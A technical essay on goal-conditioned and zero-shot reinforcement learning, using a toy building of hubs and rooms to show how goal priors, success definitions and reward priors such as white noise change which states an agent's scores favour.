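Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2023), in *Stein Variational Goal Generation for adaptive Exploration in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent whose goals are chosen by rarity alone has no reason, once it has visited everything, to return to places that it reached by luck and can't reach reliably. Their method predicts the agent's chance of success at each goal and estimates whether the goal is possible. It keeps 100 candidate goals, which move toward areas of intermediate difficulty but repel one another, so they don't all gather in one place. After the agent has mastered every goal, no area attracts the candidates more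 than any other, and they spread evenly over the valid goals. In the building, L and R would then return to 0.6 and 0.4.

In the mazes and in two robot-arm tasks with added obstacles, this method reached more of the valid goals than MEGA or Goal GAN. It did about as well as they did with a four-legged robot in a maze and on a hard version of an object-picking task. When Castanet and colleagues added walls partway through training, their agent returned to its best performance, while agents trained with the other two methods stayed below theirs. Each result comes from only four training runs, and the goals had few dimensions.

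### Favouring goals the agent can reach

Curricula need an agent that can try new goals. An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can only choose how to pair the states and goals it already has. Random pairs are useful because they let the agent join parts of different trajectories, for example to reach the end of one from the start of another. But in many random pairs the goal can't be reached from the state, and methods that keep the agent close to the recorded actions may then teach it actions that don't lead to the goal.

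*Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) keeps the random goals but gives more weight to those the agent can probably reach. A classifier C estimates whether a goal is reachable from a given state and action. Later states of the same trajectory serve as positive examples. The random goals serve as unlabelled examples, not negative ones, because some of them are reachable even though no trajectory in the data shows it. The classifier's only input is the learned value of the state, action and goal, and its output lies between 0 and 1. The weight of a random goal is then

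$$w(s,g,a) \;\propto\; e^{\,C(s,g,a)}$$

The exponential keeps every weight above zero, in case the learned value is wrong and the classifier rejects a goal the agent could reach. It also limits how much the method can favour reachable goals. Since C is at most 1, no goal gets more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another.

If random goals are drawn uniformly, the classifier is perfect, and an agent in L opens the door to a, then only a is still reachable, so a has weight e and the other four rooms have weight 1. L can reach a, b and c, so its score is (e + 2)/(e + 4), or about 0.70. R's score is (e + 1)/(e + 4), or about 0.55. Both scores are higher than under uniform goals, but L is still ahead. If the weight were C itself, every goal would be the room behind the chosen door, and L and R would both score 1, as they do under hindsight relabelling. The exponential weight, a precaution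 against errors in the classifier, therefore preserves L's advantage.

The experiments used six simulated tasks, two with a robot arm and four in which a robot hand turns an object. Half of each main dataset came from an expert and half from random behaviour. Each result is an average over ten training runs. Adding the method to TD3BC, a standard algorithm, raised the score for turning a block about one axis from 32.8 to 49.4 and the score for pushing an object from 28.2 to 34.2.

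The paper concludes that the method helps less when the dataset contains less expert behaviour, but its results on the block and pushing tasks differ. On the block task, the gain disappears when only a tenth of the data comes from the expert (17.9 without the method and 17.5 with it). On the pushing task, with the same share of expert data, the method raises the score from 4.6 to 28.3, a far larger gain than with the better dataset. The paper notes that the method depends on reliable learned values, and these may be harder to get for a hand turning a block than for an arm pushing a box.

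### Goals that record only part of a state

Each of these rules samples a state to use as a goal, but a goal usually describes only some features of the state. A goal map is a function that takes a state and returns the goal that state satisfies. The simplest example in *Hindsight Experience Replay* maps a position (x, y) to x alone, so every point with the right x counts as success. In the paper's robot tasks, the map keeps the object's position and ignores the arm.

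Suppose the building's map labels rooms a, b and c only as "left" and rooms d and e only as "right". If the rule draws each label half the time, L and R both score 1/2, as they tied earlier when all the rooms behind a hub had the same shape.

The tie depends on drawing the labels equally often. If the rule instead draws one of the five rooms at random and then applies the map, "left" comes up three times in five, and the scores are 0.6 and 0.4 again. With the data from the agent that usually turned right, they are 0.3 and 0.7. Hindsight relabelling works in this order, starting from a state the agent reached and then looking up the goal.

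A map can also give the hub with fewer doors the higher score. If rooms a, b, c and d are red, room e is blue, and the goal is a colour, an agent in R can reach both colours, but an agent in L can reach only red. R scores 1 however the rule draws its goals. L scores 0.5 if the rule draws each colour with equal probability, and 0.8 if it draws each room with equal probability and uses that room's colour as the goal.

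*GCHR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly assumes that an agent can move between any two states that share a goal, and that both are about equally good starting points for every other goal. This is reasonable for a robot standing in one place and facing different ways. It fails in the building if the map labels both L and R "hub". An agent told to go to a hub can then choose either one, but room a is reachable only from L. Training on the goal "hub" would give the agent no reason to prefer the hub with more doors, and it might get stuck behind R on its way to a.

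Unlike ordinary goal-conditioned training, GCHR also lets goals influence one another. While the agent learns to reach one goal, the method pulls its policy towards the actions it would take for other goals it visited on the same trajectory. Those goals may be useful stepping stones. A second term encourages the agent to repeat actions that led to a relabelled goal. In a simulated pushing task, the agent succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 9.4% for the same learning algorithm with relabelling alone. Agents in the original relabelling paper solved a similar task almost perfectly, so the gap probably reflects how fast the agents learn rather than how well they could eventually do.

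This pull can make the agent's behaviour depend on where it went in the past. Suppose 70% of its attempts to reach a ended behind R. The goals it visited on those attempts tell it to turn right at the fork, even though the current goal is a. Let x be the probability of turning right, and let success be worth 1. With the paper's default weight of 0.2 on the pull, and leaving out the term for repeated actions, the agent maximises

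$$(1-x) \;+\; 0.2\,\big[\,0.7\ln x + 0.3\ln(1-x)\,\big]$$

The best x is about 0.13, so the agent turns the wrong way 13% of the time even though it has the information that a is behind L. The effect fades as training continues, because the agent goes left on most new attempts to reach a, and the visited goals then point left as well.

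## How the definition of reaching a goal changes the ranking

Even with the goals and their probabilities fixed, a state's score depends on what counts as reaching a goal. The definition makes little difference for the five rooms, which no agent ever leaves, but it matters when the goals include places where an agent can't stay.

### Three formulas

Modirshanechi and colleagues distinguish three definitions of reaching a goal that researchers often conflate. The agent starts in state s at step 0 with goal g, and S_t is its state after t steps.

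$$J_{\text{repeat}}(s,g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=g\}\Big]$$

$$J_{\text{exact}}(s,g) = \Pr(S_K = g)$$

$$J_{\text{window}}(s,g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_g-1}\,\mathbf{1}\{T_g\le K\}\big]$$

The symbol **1**{...} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Under the first formula, the agent earns a reward on every step it spends at the goal. Under the second, only its position at step K matters. Under the third, it earns a single reward for its first visit, at step T_g, if this comes within K steps.

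The exact-time score equals the repeated-reward score if the agent doesn't know the exact time and each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the one that counts.

### Different best policies

Proposition 4.1 in the paper states that these definitions can require different policies, and its proof uses an agent that has to cross a river. The agent can walk to the goal by a bridge in three steps, or try to jump, either at once or after walking one step. A failed jump leaves it trapped. Suppose a jump succeeds 8% of the time from the first spot and 10% from the second, K is 2, γ is 0.5, and an agent at the goal stays there.

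| Plan | Repeated reward | Exact time | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk all the way | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk one step, then jump | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Jump at once | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A different plan comes first in each column. Walking is slow but certain, which suits an agent that can collect rewards indefinitely. The other two definitions give nothing for arriving at step 3. Exact timing favours the more reliable jump because arriving at step 1 earns no bonus, while the discounted window favours the earlier jump. If ε₁ and ε₂ are the success rates from the two spots, each plan comes first under one definition whenever max(√ε₁, ε₂) < γ < ε₁/ε₂.

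### Same policy, different ranking

The conflict disappears under several conditions. If only the next step counts, the three definitions are identical. A window that never ends has the same best stationary policies (those that don't depend on the time) as repeated reward. In an environment without randomness, the shortest path is best under both the window and repeated reward, whatever the window's length. If the agent can wait in any state, an undiscounted window gives the same optimal values as exact timing, because an agent that reaches the goal early can wait there until step K.

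These results mostly concern policies, though, and two definitions with the same best policy can still rank states differently. For a window that never closes, Modirshanechi and colleagues derive

$$J_{\text{repeat}}(s,g) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\,J_{\text{window}}(g,g)}\;J_{\text{window}}(s,g)$$

The fraction depends on how soon the agent can be at g again after reaching it. It is 1 for a goal where the agent can stay and 1 − γ for a goal it can visit only once. Repeated reward therefore gives less weight to goals the agent can only pass through.

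In the building, the definition of reaching a goal can change whether the fork F or the hub L ranks higher. Suppose all eight states are equally likely goals. From F, the agent can pass through either hub after one step and be in any room after two. From L, it can be in any of three rooms after one step. F averages (2 + 5γ)/8 under the window and (2 + 3γ)/8 under repeated reward, while L averages 3/8 under both. At γ = 0.25, F ranks above L under the window (0.41 versus 0.375) but below it under repeated reward (0.34 versus 0.375), although the agent follows the same shortest paths in both cases.

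### What being told the goal adds

A high score can come from the agent's choices or from an environment that takes it to the goal anyway. Goal sensitivity, the improvement from pursuing the right goal instead of a random one, measures the first part. Write J(s, g, π_{g′}) for the score on goal g of an agent that is pursuing g′. With N equally likely goals,

$$C(s) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{g,\,g'}\big[\,J(s,g,\pi_g) - J(s,g,\pi_{g'})\,\big]$$

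Goal sensitivity can't be negative if the agent does at least as well on each goal when pursuing that goal as when pursuing another.

Theorem 5.1 relates it to the average performance J(s). For repeated reward and exact timing,

$$J(s) = C(s) + \frac{1}{N}$$

This is because the agent is always in exactly one state. Whatever goal it is pursuing, its probabilities of being in each of the N states at step K add up to 1, so its average score on a random goal is 1/N. The same holds for discounted shares of time. This 1/N baseline is the same for every state, so any difference between two states' averages is a difference in goal sensitivity.

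The window breaks this argument because an agent can visit several states before it closes, and each visit would have counted as a success for some goal. The theorem then gives only a lower bound:

$$J(s) \;\ge\; \frac{N}{N-1}\,C(s)$$

The two sides are equal only if the agent never reaches a goal while pursuing a different one. High goal sensitivity implies a high window score, but goal sensitivity can be low even when the window score is high.

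Maximising goal sensitivity is also no longer the same as maximising performance. Suppose there are four states: a start, two goals and a trap. The safe route to the second goal passes through the first, and the direct route ends in the trap 10% of the time. All four states are possible goals, the window is two steps long and there is no discounting. Taking the direct route lowers average performance by 0.025. It also raises goal sensitivity by 0.0375, because the agent no longer visits the first goal on its way to the second. The theorem limits the performance lost by choosing the most goal-sensitive policy to 1 − N·C*/(N − 1), where C* is the highest possible goal sensitivity.

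Under exact timing, C* in effect counts the agent's options. Modirshanechi and colleagues relate it to empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can influence where it will be after K steps. In an environment without randomness, empowerment is log(1 + N·C*), where 1 + N·C* is the number of states the agent can choose to be in at step K. For L, that number is 1 + 8 × 2/8 = 3, one for each door.

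### High scores without any control

Two environments, each with two states, x and y, show how far the window can separate performance from control. In the first, the agent has no choice and must alternate between x and y. In the second, it can stay or move on every step. In both environments, the agent starts in x, and x and y are equally likely to be the goal.

| Definition | Forced to alternate | Free to stay or move |
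|---|---|---|
| Window of two steps, no discounting | 1 | 1 |
| Exact time, step 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Repeated reward | 1/2 | 1 |

The forced agent is in y at step 1 and back in x at step 2, so it visits both possible goals within the window. If it must be at the goal at exactly step 2, it succeeds half the time, because it is always in x then. Under repeated reward, it scores 1/(1 + γ) when the goal is y and γ/(1 + γ) when the goal is x, which average 1/2 for every discount factor γ.

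The forced agent's goal sensitivity is zero under all three definitions, since it does the same thing whatever its goal is. In the free environment, an agent that goes straight to its goal and stays there has a goal sensitivity of 1/2. Under the window definition, though, it could alternate like the forced agent and still score 1. Discounting helps only a little, as the forced agent's window score falls only to 0.95 at γ = 0.9.

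A similar loop can upset the ranking in the building. Add a platform, P, from which a tram carries the agent past four stops in an endless circle, with no way to get off. There are now 13 states, all equally likely goals. With an undiscounted window of four steps, P scores 4/13 and L scores 3/13. Under exact timing at step 4, or under repeated reward, L still scores 3/13 but P falls to 1/13, level with a room that has no exit. **A window can therefore make a state look broadly valuable although the agent controls nothing there.**

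Training methods also differ in how they define reaching a goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that Goal GAN relies on the chance of reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps, which is a window definition. Averaged over goals, that chance would favour the platform. Hindsight relabelling with a trajectory's final state is closer to the exact-timing definition, and contrastive methods, which learn to predict future states, typically use repeated reward.

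### Arriving and staying

The simulated humanoid in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) also visits its goal without controlling its position there. It lunges at the target and falls over on arrival. The training objective counted only the time until the first visit, so it did not reward slowing down. The paper fixes this by counting the goal as reached only after the agent has been there for k steps in a row. With k = 2, the forced agent in the two-state environment would never succeed, while the free agent always could.

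*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026) reports both the share of episodes in which an agent reaches its goal at least once and the time it spends there. The paper compares two versions of its method on a task in which a robot arm moves a cylinder. One version practises by heading for the final goal, and the other by heading for intermediate waypoints, each held in place for 25 steps.

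| Measure | Final goal | Waypoints |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reach the goal | 69% | 48% |
| Steps at the goal, out of 1,000 | 247 | 281 |
| Share of steps at the goal after first reaching it | 39% | 66% |

The version that succeeds more often spends less time at the goal. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to the waypoints, which give the agent practice at standing still. Each version had only five training runs, and the difference in total time at the goal is within the uncertainty, but the difference in how well the agents stay there once they arrive is large. Although these scores compare training methods rather than starting states, they show that success rate and time at the goal can favour different agents even when the task wasn't designed as a counterexample.

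### A penalty for every step

Another common reward is −1 on every step until the agent reaches its goal. The optimal value is then minus the length of the shortest path to the goal, as *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) explains. Averaging this value over goals ranks states by their average distance to the goals, which seems a sensible measure of how well placed they are.

Goals the agent can't reach cause the trouble because their distance is infinite. With the five rooms as equally likely goals and no discounting, F has an average value of −2. L, R and every room have an average of minus infinity, so a hub with three doors gets the same value as a dead end.

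Discounting makes the averages finite, but unreachable goals still dominate them. An endless penalty of −1 per step adds up to −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at γ = 0.99. L then averages −40.6 and R averages −60.4. The two unreachable rooms contribute −40 of L's average, and the three reachable ones contribute −0.6.

The order is nevertheless the same as for a reward on arrival. If T_g is the time of arrival, and γ^{T_g} counts as zero when the agent never arrives, the value under the penalty is

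$$V_{\text{penalty}}(s,g) = -\,\frac{1-\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T_g}\big]}{1-\gamma}$$

This reward is the discounted arrival reward minus a constant, then rescaled. When γ is below 1 and there is no deadline, the two rewards always rank states the same way. But their zero points differ. With an arrival reward, an unreachable goal contributes nothing. *SUN* (2026), a method for choosing exploration goals, relies on this to avoid goals that are rare only because no policy can reach them.

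Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, studied problems with a single goal where every policy might lead to a state from which the goal is unreachable. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so minimising expected cost can't choose between them. One solution is to set a finite penalty, D, for failure and let the agent give up when the expected cost of continuing reaches D. This suits someone who might miss a concert and lose the price of the ticket. For mountaineers risking their lives, Kolobov and colleagues instead maximise the probability of success and use expected cost only to break ties. The two approaches choose the same policies if D is high enough.

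When we average over many goals, D determines how much having more reachable goals counts relative to having closer ones. Suppose each of L's three rooms is at the end of a 20-step corridor, while R's two rooms are still one step away. Counting each failure as D steps, the average is (60 + 2D)/5 steps for L and (2 + 3D)/5 for R, so L is better only if D is above 58. With discounting instead of a penalty for failure, L is better only if γ is above about 0.979. Ranking by the probability of success would put L first however long its corridors were.

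*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the penalty for missing a time limit on the time needed to reset the robot. That is a practical choice for a single task, but in an average over many goals, the penalty would also help determine which states look broadly valuable.

### When some goals are likelier than others

Uneven goal probabilities leave the value for each goal unchanged, but they break the identity J = C + 1/N, because the score for pursuing a random goal is no longer the same everywhere. In an appendix, Modirshanechi and colleagues weight both goals in the definition of C by their probabilities and prove that, for repeated reward and exact timing,

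$$p_{\min} + C(s) \;\le\; J(s) \;\le\; p_{\max} + C(s)$$

where p_min and p_max are the probabilities of the least and most likely goals. The most goal-sensitive policy can now fall short of the best performance by as much as p_max − p_min. For the window, the lower bound becomes C(s)/(1 − p_min).

Requiring the agent to reach the goal at an exact step therefore no longer prevents an agent without control from scoring high. If x is the goal 90% of the time in the forced two-state environment, an agent that starts in x scores 0.9 at step 2 and one that starts in y scores 0.1, although neither can influence where it ends up.

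In the original building, the earlier prior gives a, b and c a probability of 0.1 each and d and e 0.35 each. As before, L is worth 0.3 to an agent that knows its goal and 0.1 to one that doesn't, while R is worth 0.7 and 0.35 to the same two agents. Of R's lead of 0.4, 0.25 comes from being near likelier goals and 0.15 from letting the agent make better use of knowing its goal. Room d scores 0.35 whether or not the agent knows its goal, so a dead end ranks above L, which has three doors.

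## Reward priors in zero-shot reinforcement learning

Users can only ask a goal-conditioned agent to reach a place, but they can give a zero-shot agent any reward function, for example one with a small reward in room b, a large reward in e and a penalty in c. The prior for a zero-shot agent therefore has to specify how large the rewards are in each room and whether they tend to rise and fall together, as well as which rooms are likely goals.

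### Training and prompting

Touati and colleagues describe a zero-shot agent that works in two phases. In the first, it has a dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action and the next state, but no rewards. From these it learns a family of policies π_z, one for each task vector z. In the second, it receives a reward function, either as a formula or as a list of states with their rewards. The agent converts this into a task vector with a short calculation and follows the matching policy, with no further training or planning. Most of their experiments used 10,000 labelled states to compute a task vector of 50 numbers. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that this conversion is necessarily approximate.

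The first phase has no real task, but a policy has to be trained on something, so most methods make up rewards by drawing task vectors at random. Di Ventura and colleagues call this "pseudo reward-free" training, because the agent learns from rewards that carry no information about the tasks it will get later. They put the two best-known approaches, universal successor features and forward-backward representations, in this category.

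### Successor features

Successor features start from a list of numbers φ(s) that describes each state. The successor features of an action are the discounted sum of the features the agent will meet after taking it:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,\varphi(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = φ(s) · z, then the value of the action is ψ · z. The agent can therefore evaluate a policy on a new reward of this kind with one multiplication.

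Suppose the only feature of a room is its position along a wall, with a, b and c at −1, 0 and 1, d at −3 and e at 3. At γ = 0.9, taking the door from L to c has a successor feature of 10, because the agent then stays at position 1 forever. If z is 0.5, taking that door has a value of 5. Universal successor features extend this to a family of policies by taking z as an input. The policy π_z picks the action with the highest ψ(s, a, z) · z.

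To prompt the agent, the user's rewards go through a least-squares regression on the features:

$$z_r \;=\; \arg\min_z\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[(r(s)-\varphi(s)\cdot z)^2\big]$$

ρ is the data distribution, so errors in common states count for more than errors in rare ones. If the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features, the regression recovers the weights, and an agent that has learned its successor features exactly then acts optimally. Otherwise, the data distribution affects which reward the agent infers. For example, suppose the user gives c and d a reward of 1 and the other rooms 0. If a, b and c each make up 0.3 of the data and d and e each make up 0.05, then z is 0.1, and an agent in L goes to c. If a, b and c each make up 0.1 and d and e each make up 0.35, then z is about −0.15, and the agent goes to a, where the reward is 0.

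*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that the regression mostly fits common, low-reward states when the states with the highest rewards are rare. Its method starts from the regression's answer and adjusts z to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of high-reward and low-reward states. This improved performance on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. The method changes only the prompt z, so the policies and the rewards used to train them stay the same.

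### Forward-backward representations

Successor features need someone to supply φ. Forward-backward representations avoid this by modelling where each policy goes. Let M^π(s, a, s′) be the discounted number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in s. The method learns two functions, F and B, such that

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \;\approx\; F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

F describes where the policy π_z leads after taking action a in state s, and B describes the state it arrives in. The policy picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. The task vector z for a reward function r is the average of r(s)B(s) over the data. If the formula for M holds exactly, π_z is optimal for every reward function when z is computed this way.

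*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that, to be exact for every reward function, the task vector needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action. The building has 12 such combinations, counting staying put as one action in each room. In continuous environments, no finite number is enough. With a shorter vector, the error in the optimal value is arbitrarily large for some reward functions. It is also unclear whether the usual training procedure converges, since F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F.

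Forward-backward training has a reward prior in practice, although its stated aim, predicting visits, doesn't include one. Ollivier describes it as having "no explicit distribution over downstream tasks" and compares it to learning a model of the world. But random draws of the task vector z determine which policies the method learns to predict visits for. Touati and colleagues draw half of their task vectors uniformly from a sphere, and the other half are the task vectors for reaching random states from the data. With exact representations, this choice wouldn't matter, because the policy for each z would be optimal anyway. With approximate ones, it matters because it determines which tasks the network is trained on.

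### The prior behind successor features

Successor features have a more definite one. Ollivier shows that they implicitly assume white noise, a prior under which every state's reward is independent of every other:

$$\beta(r)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s)^2\Big)$$

This makes each state's reward normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/ρ(s). The rarer a state is in the data, the more its reward varies.

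Different reward functions can share a task vector z, and the best policy for z is the one that is optimal for their mean. Under white noise, that mean is exactly φ(s) · z, the reward that successor features use to train π_z. This holds because the regression weights squared error by ρ(s) and white noise gives rewards a variance of 1/ρ(s), so on average every state contributes equally to the weighted sum. The part of the reward that the features miss is then independent of the part they capture and averages to zero.

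Under priors other than white noise, the same task vector can require a different policy. Suppose the feature is again position and all five rooms are equally common, but the task is always to reach one room, which pays 5. The regression gives z = 0.25 when that room is c and z = 0.75 when it is e. Each of the five rooms produces a different number, so an agent trained for this prior could learn that 0.25 means "go to c". An agent using successor features instead treats 0.25 as a reward of 0.25 times the position. When the reward is in c, this agent goes from the fork to e, the highest position, and gets nothing. Under white noise, e would have been the right choice, because it has the highest expected reward when the task vector is 0.25.

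Touati and colleagues saw something similar in a maze, where several ways of learning features failed almost completely. They suggest that training gave these methods no incentive to learn anything beyond the agent's coordinates, which already describe its position well. But a weighted sum of two coordinates can't represent a reward for reaching a goal in the middle of a maze.

### Goals that pay more when they are rare

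The rankings of L and R under each prior below are exact for a finite building. They assume an optimal policy for every reward function and, except where stated, ignore visits to F, L and R, so the five rooms' frequencies add up to 1. A hub's score is its POWER, here the expected reward in the best room behind it. A trained network's values can be far from exact. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) found that a forward-backward agent in a maze predicted higher values when its dataset was smaller and poorer, even though its policies earned little reward.

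Ollivier's goal-reaching prior draws a state s* from the data and gives it a reward that is larger the rarer it is:

$$r(s) = \frac{1}{\rho(s^*)}\ \text{ if } s=s^*,\qquad r(s)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The scaling is needed in continuous environments, where an agent that acts with some randomness has zero probability of reaching an exact point, so a reward of 1 at the goal would make every value zero. The scaled reward is the limit of giving a reward inside a small ball around the goal and increasing that reward as the ball shrinks.

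In the building, the scaling cancels the effect of the data distribution on the scores. Room a is the goal with probability ρ(a) and gives a reward of 1/ρ(a), so it adds exactly 1 to the score of any state that can reach it. L scores 3 and R scores 2, whether the agent that collected the data usually turned left or right. A room that never appears in the data still adds nothing, but a single visit is enough for it to count in full.

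The cancellation applies only to the average. When d and e have frequencies of 0.35 each, one of them is still the goal in 70% of draws, so R is the right first move 70% of the time. L scores higher because its goals each give a reward of 10, while those behind R each give about 2.9.

Scaling the reward also makes the score depend on how finely the rooms are divided. If d is split into three equally visited cubicles, each is the goal a third as often as d was and gives three times the reward, so each contributes 1. R then scores 4 and beats L. With goals drawn from the data and a fixed reward of 1, the split doesn't change the score, because the three cubicles together are the goal exactly as often as d was. When goals are sampled from data, the score can therefore be independent of either how often the agent visited each room or how the rooms are divided, but neither of these two rules achieves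 both.

### White noise and rare rooms

White noise doesn't cancel the data distribution. Under it, every reward function is as likely as its negative, so the expected best reward behind a hub is minus the expected worst. The score is therefore half the expected gap between the best and the worst room:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i\big] \;=\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i r_i-\min_i r_i\big]$$

A single room scores 0 because it has no gap. For independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, two rooms score 0.564σ and three score 0.846σ. If all five rooms are equally common, L therefore outscores R by 3 to 2, the same ratio as for equally likely goals.

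When the data is uneven, σ differs between the hubs. If a, b and c each have a frequency of 0.3 and d and e each have 0.05, σ is 1/√0.3 ≈ 1.83 behind L and 1/√0.05 ≈ 4.47 behind R. L then scores 0.846 × 1.83 = 1.55 and R scores 0.564 × 4.47 = 2.52. If a, b and c instead each have a frequency of 0.1 and d and e each have 0.35, L scores 2.68 and R scores 0.95.

| Prior | L, with a, b, c at 0.1 | R, with d, e at 0.35 | L, with a, b, c at 0.3 | R, with d, e at 0.05 |
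|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals from the data, reward 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Goals from the data, reward 1/frequency | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| White noise | 2.68 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 2.52 |

The first and last rows rank the hubs in opposite order for both datasets, because goals drawn from the data favour the hub whose rooms were visited more often and white noise favours the other hub. Under white noise, L's third room still gives it an advantage, so L ranks higher as long as each room behind R appears in the data more than 4/9 as often as each room behind L.

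White noise is an IID prior only if every state appears equally often in the data, so the theorem guarantees that L has more POWER only in that case. With uneven data, the count is the same as for the lopsided goal prior. L has more POWER in nine of the ten ways of placing the two rare rooms, and less only when both are behind R.

Ollivier presents white noise as one of the most uninformative priors available, and it is uninformative in the sense that the reward in one state gives no information about the reward in another. But its variance at state s is 1/ρ(s), so it assumes that rewards tend to be larger, whether positive or negative, in states that are rarer in the data. This variance has a good mathematical justification, since the prior still makes sense in continuous spaces and a program can estimate everything it needs from samples. It is less clear why a user's rewards should follow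 the same rule. A room can be rare in the data because it offered the exploring agent little novelty or because its door was hard to open, and neither suggests that users will care about it more.

Dividing a room has an even larger effect here than under scaled goals. If all five rooms are equally common and the carpenter then splits d into three cubicles, each cubicle has a frequency of 1/15 and a standard deviation of about 3.87. The cubicles alone give R a score of at least 3.28, compared with 1.89 for L.

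### Between one goal and white noise

Scattered rewards connect the two priors. The designer picks a number of goals k, draws k states from the data, gives each a random weight and adds up the rewards:

$$r(s) = c_k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{w_i}{\rho(s_i^*)}\,\mathbf{1}\{s=s_i^*\}$$

The weights can be negative, so some of the "goals" are places to avoid. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution and c_k is 1/√k, the prior approaches white noise as the number of goals k grows. The variance of each state's reward is 1/ρ(s) for every k, but the shape of the distribution changes. A rare state's reward is almost always zero and occasionally very large when there is one goal, but it is nearly always moderately large, positive or negative, when there are many.

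That difference is enough to reverse the ranking. These are the scores when a, b and c have a frequency of 0.3 each and d and e have 0.05 each:

| Number of goals | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.59 |
| No limit (white noise) | 1.55 | 2.52 |

With one goal, L leads R by 3 to 2, as it does for goals that always have a positive reward. R takes the lead at five goals. An agent in R benefits from a rare room only when that room has a reward, and it usually doesn't when there are few goals. In this dataset, raising the number of goals, k, from 4 to 5 changes which hub looks more broadly valuable, even though a designer might see it as a small change in how busy the tasks are.

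### Smooth rewards

White noise lets the reward jump from very good to very bad between neighbouring states. Ollivier's Dirichlet prior makes such jumps less likely by penalising differences between states that follow each other in the data:

$$\beta(r)\propto \exp\big(-\tfrac12\|r\|^2_{\text{Dir}}\big),\qquad \|r\|^2_{\text{Dir}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(s_t)-r(s_{t+1}))^2\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[r(s)^2\big]$$

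The constant α is positive because the first term is zero when every state has the same reward, so setting α to zero would leave the overall level of the rewards unlimited.

Smoothness might hurt L, since three similar rooms offer less choice than three different ones. Checking this means including the hubs in the calculation again, because rooms a, b and c never follow one another and are linked only through L. Given L's reward, the rewards in its three rooms are independent, each with variance 1/(w + αρ), where w is the frequency of transitions from L into that room. L's reward moves all three up or down together, so it doesn't affect the gap between the best and the worst.

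If every visit to a room lasts equally long, both w and ρ are proportional to the number of visits. Smoothing then multiplies both hubs' scores by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as under white noise. L still leads by 3 to 2 when the data are even, and R still leads when its rooms are rare enough. The Dirichlet prior makes rooms behind the same hub more alike for both L and R.

### Rooms that resemble one another

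The ranking changes when L's rooms resemble each other more than R's do. Suppose all rewards are normal with variance 1, the rewards in d and e are independent, and any two of the rewards in a, b and c have a correlation of c. Each reward behind L is then the sum of a shared part with variance c and a part of its own with variance 1 − c. The shared part can't help the agent choose between rooms, so only the rest counts:

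$$\text{L scores } 0.846\sqrt{1-c},\qquad \text{R scores } 0.564$$

The scores are equal when √(1 − c) = 2/3, so c = 5/9. Above that correlation, three rooms score lower than two independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, L's score falls to 0.38.

Such equal variances occur in practice. Touati and colleagues have their network output feature vectors of the same length for every state, and they draw half of the task vectors in uniformly random directions. With successor features, the training reward φ(s) · z then has the same variance in every state, however rare. The correlation between the rewards in two states is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The 5/9 threshold applies to these rewards too, because their hub scores depend only on the distances between feature vectors. So if the network learns nearly parallel features for a, b and c, and features at right angles for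 d and e, its random training tasks favour R.

Fixing the length of the features also removes the extra weight that white noise gives to rare states. Ollivier shows that VISR, an earlier method that learns its features and policies together, almost maximises expected performance under white noise. It differs in how it normalises features and task vectors, including a fixed length for φ(s). This difference can change which states rank highest. If the features of all five rooms are at right angles to each other, the fixed-length rewards put L ahead by 3 to 2 whatever the rooms' frequencies, while white noise puts R ahead when d and e are rare.

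### Random linear functions

Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, train a network to compress 32 states and their rewards into a task vector, rather than assuming that task vectors come from a regression. A second network must then predict the rewards of other states from that vector. This requires a prior with some pattern in it. Under white noise, the 32 rewards give no information about the reward of any other state, and Frans and colleagues reject completely random functions because they can't be compressed. In response to this kind of worry, Ollivier argues that the environment itself supplies structure, because even with uninformative rewards the agent learns which states it can reach from where.

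The prior is an equal mixture of three families of reward functions. In the simplest family, the reward is a linear function of the numbers that describe the state. Each coefficient is zero with probability 0.9, to favour simple functions, and is otherwise uniform between −1 and 1.

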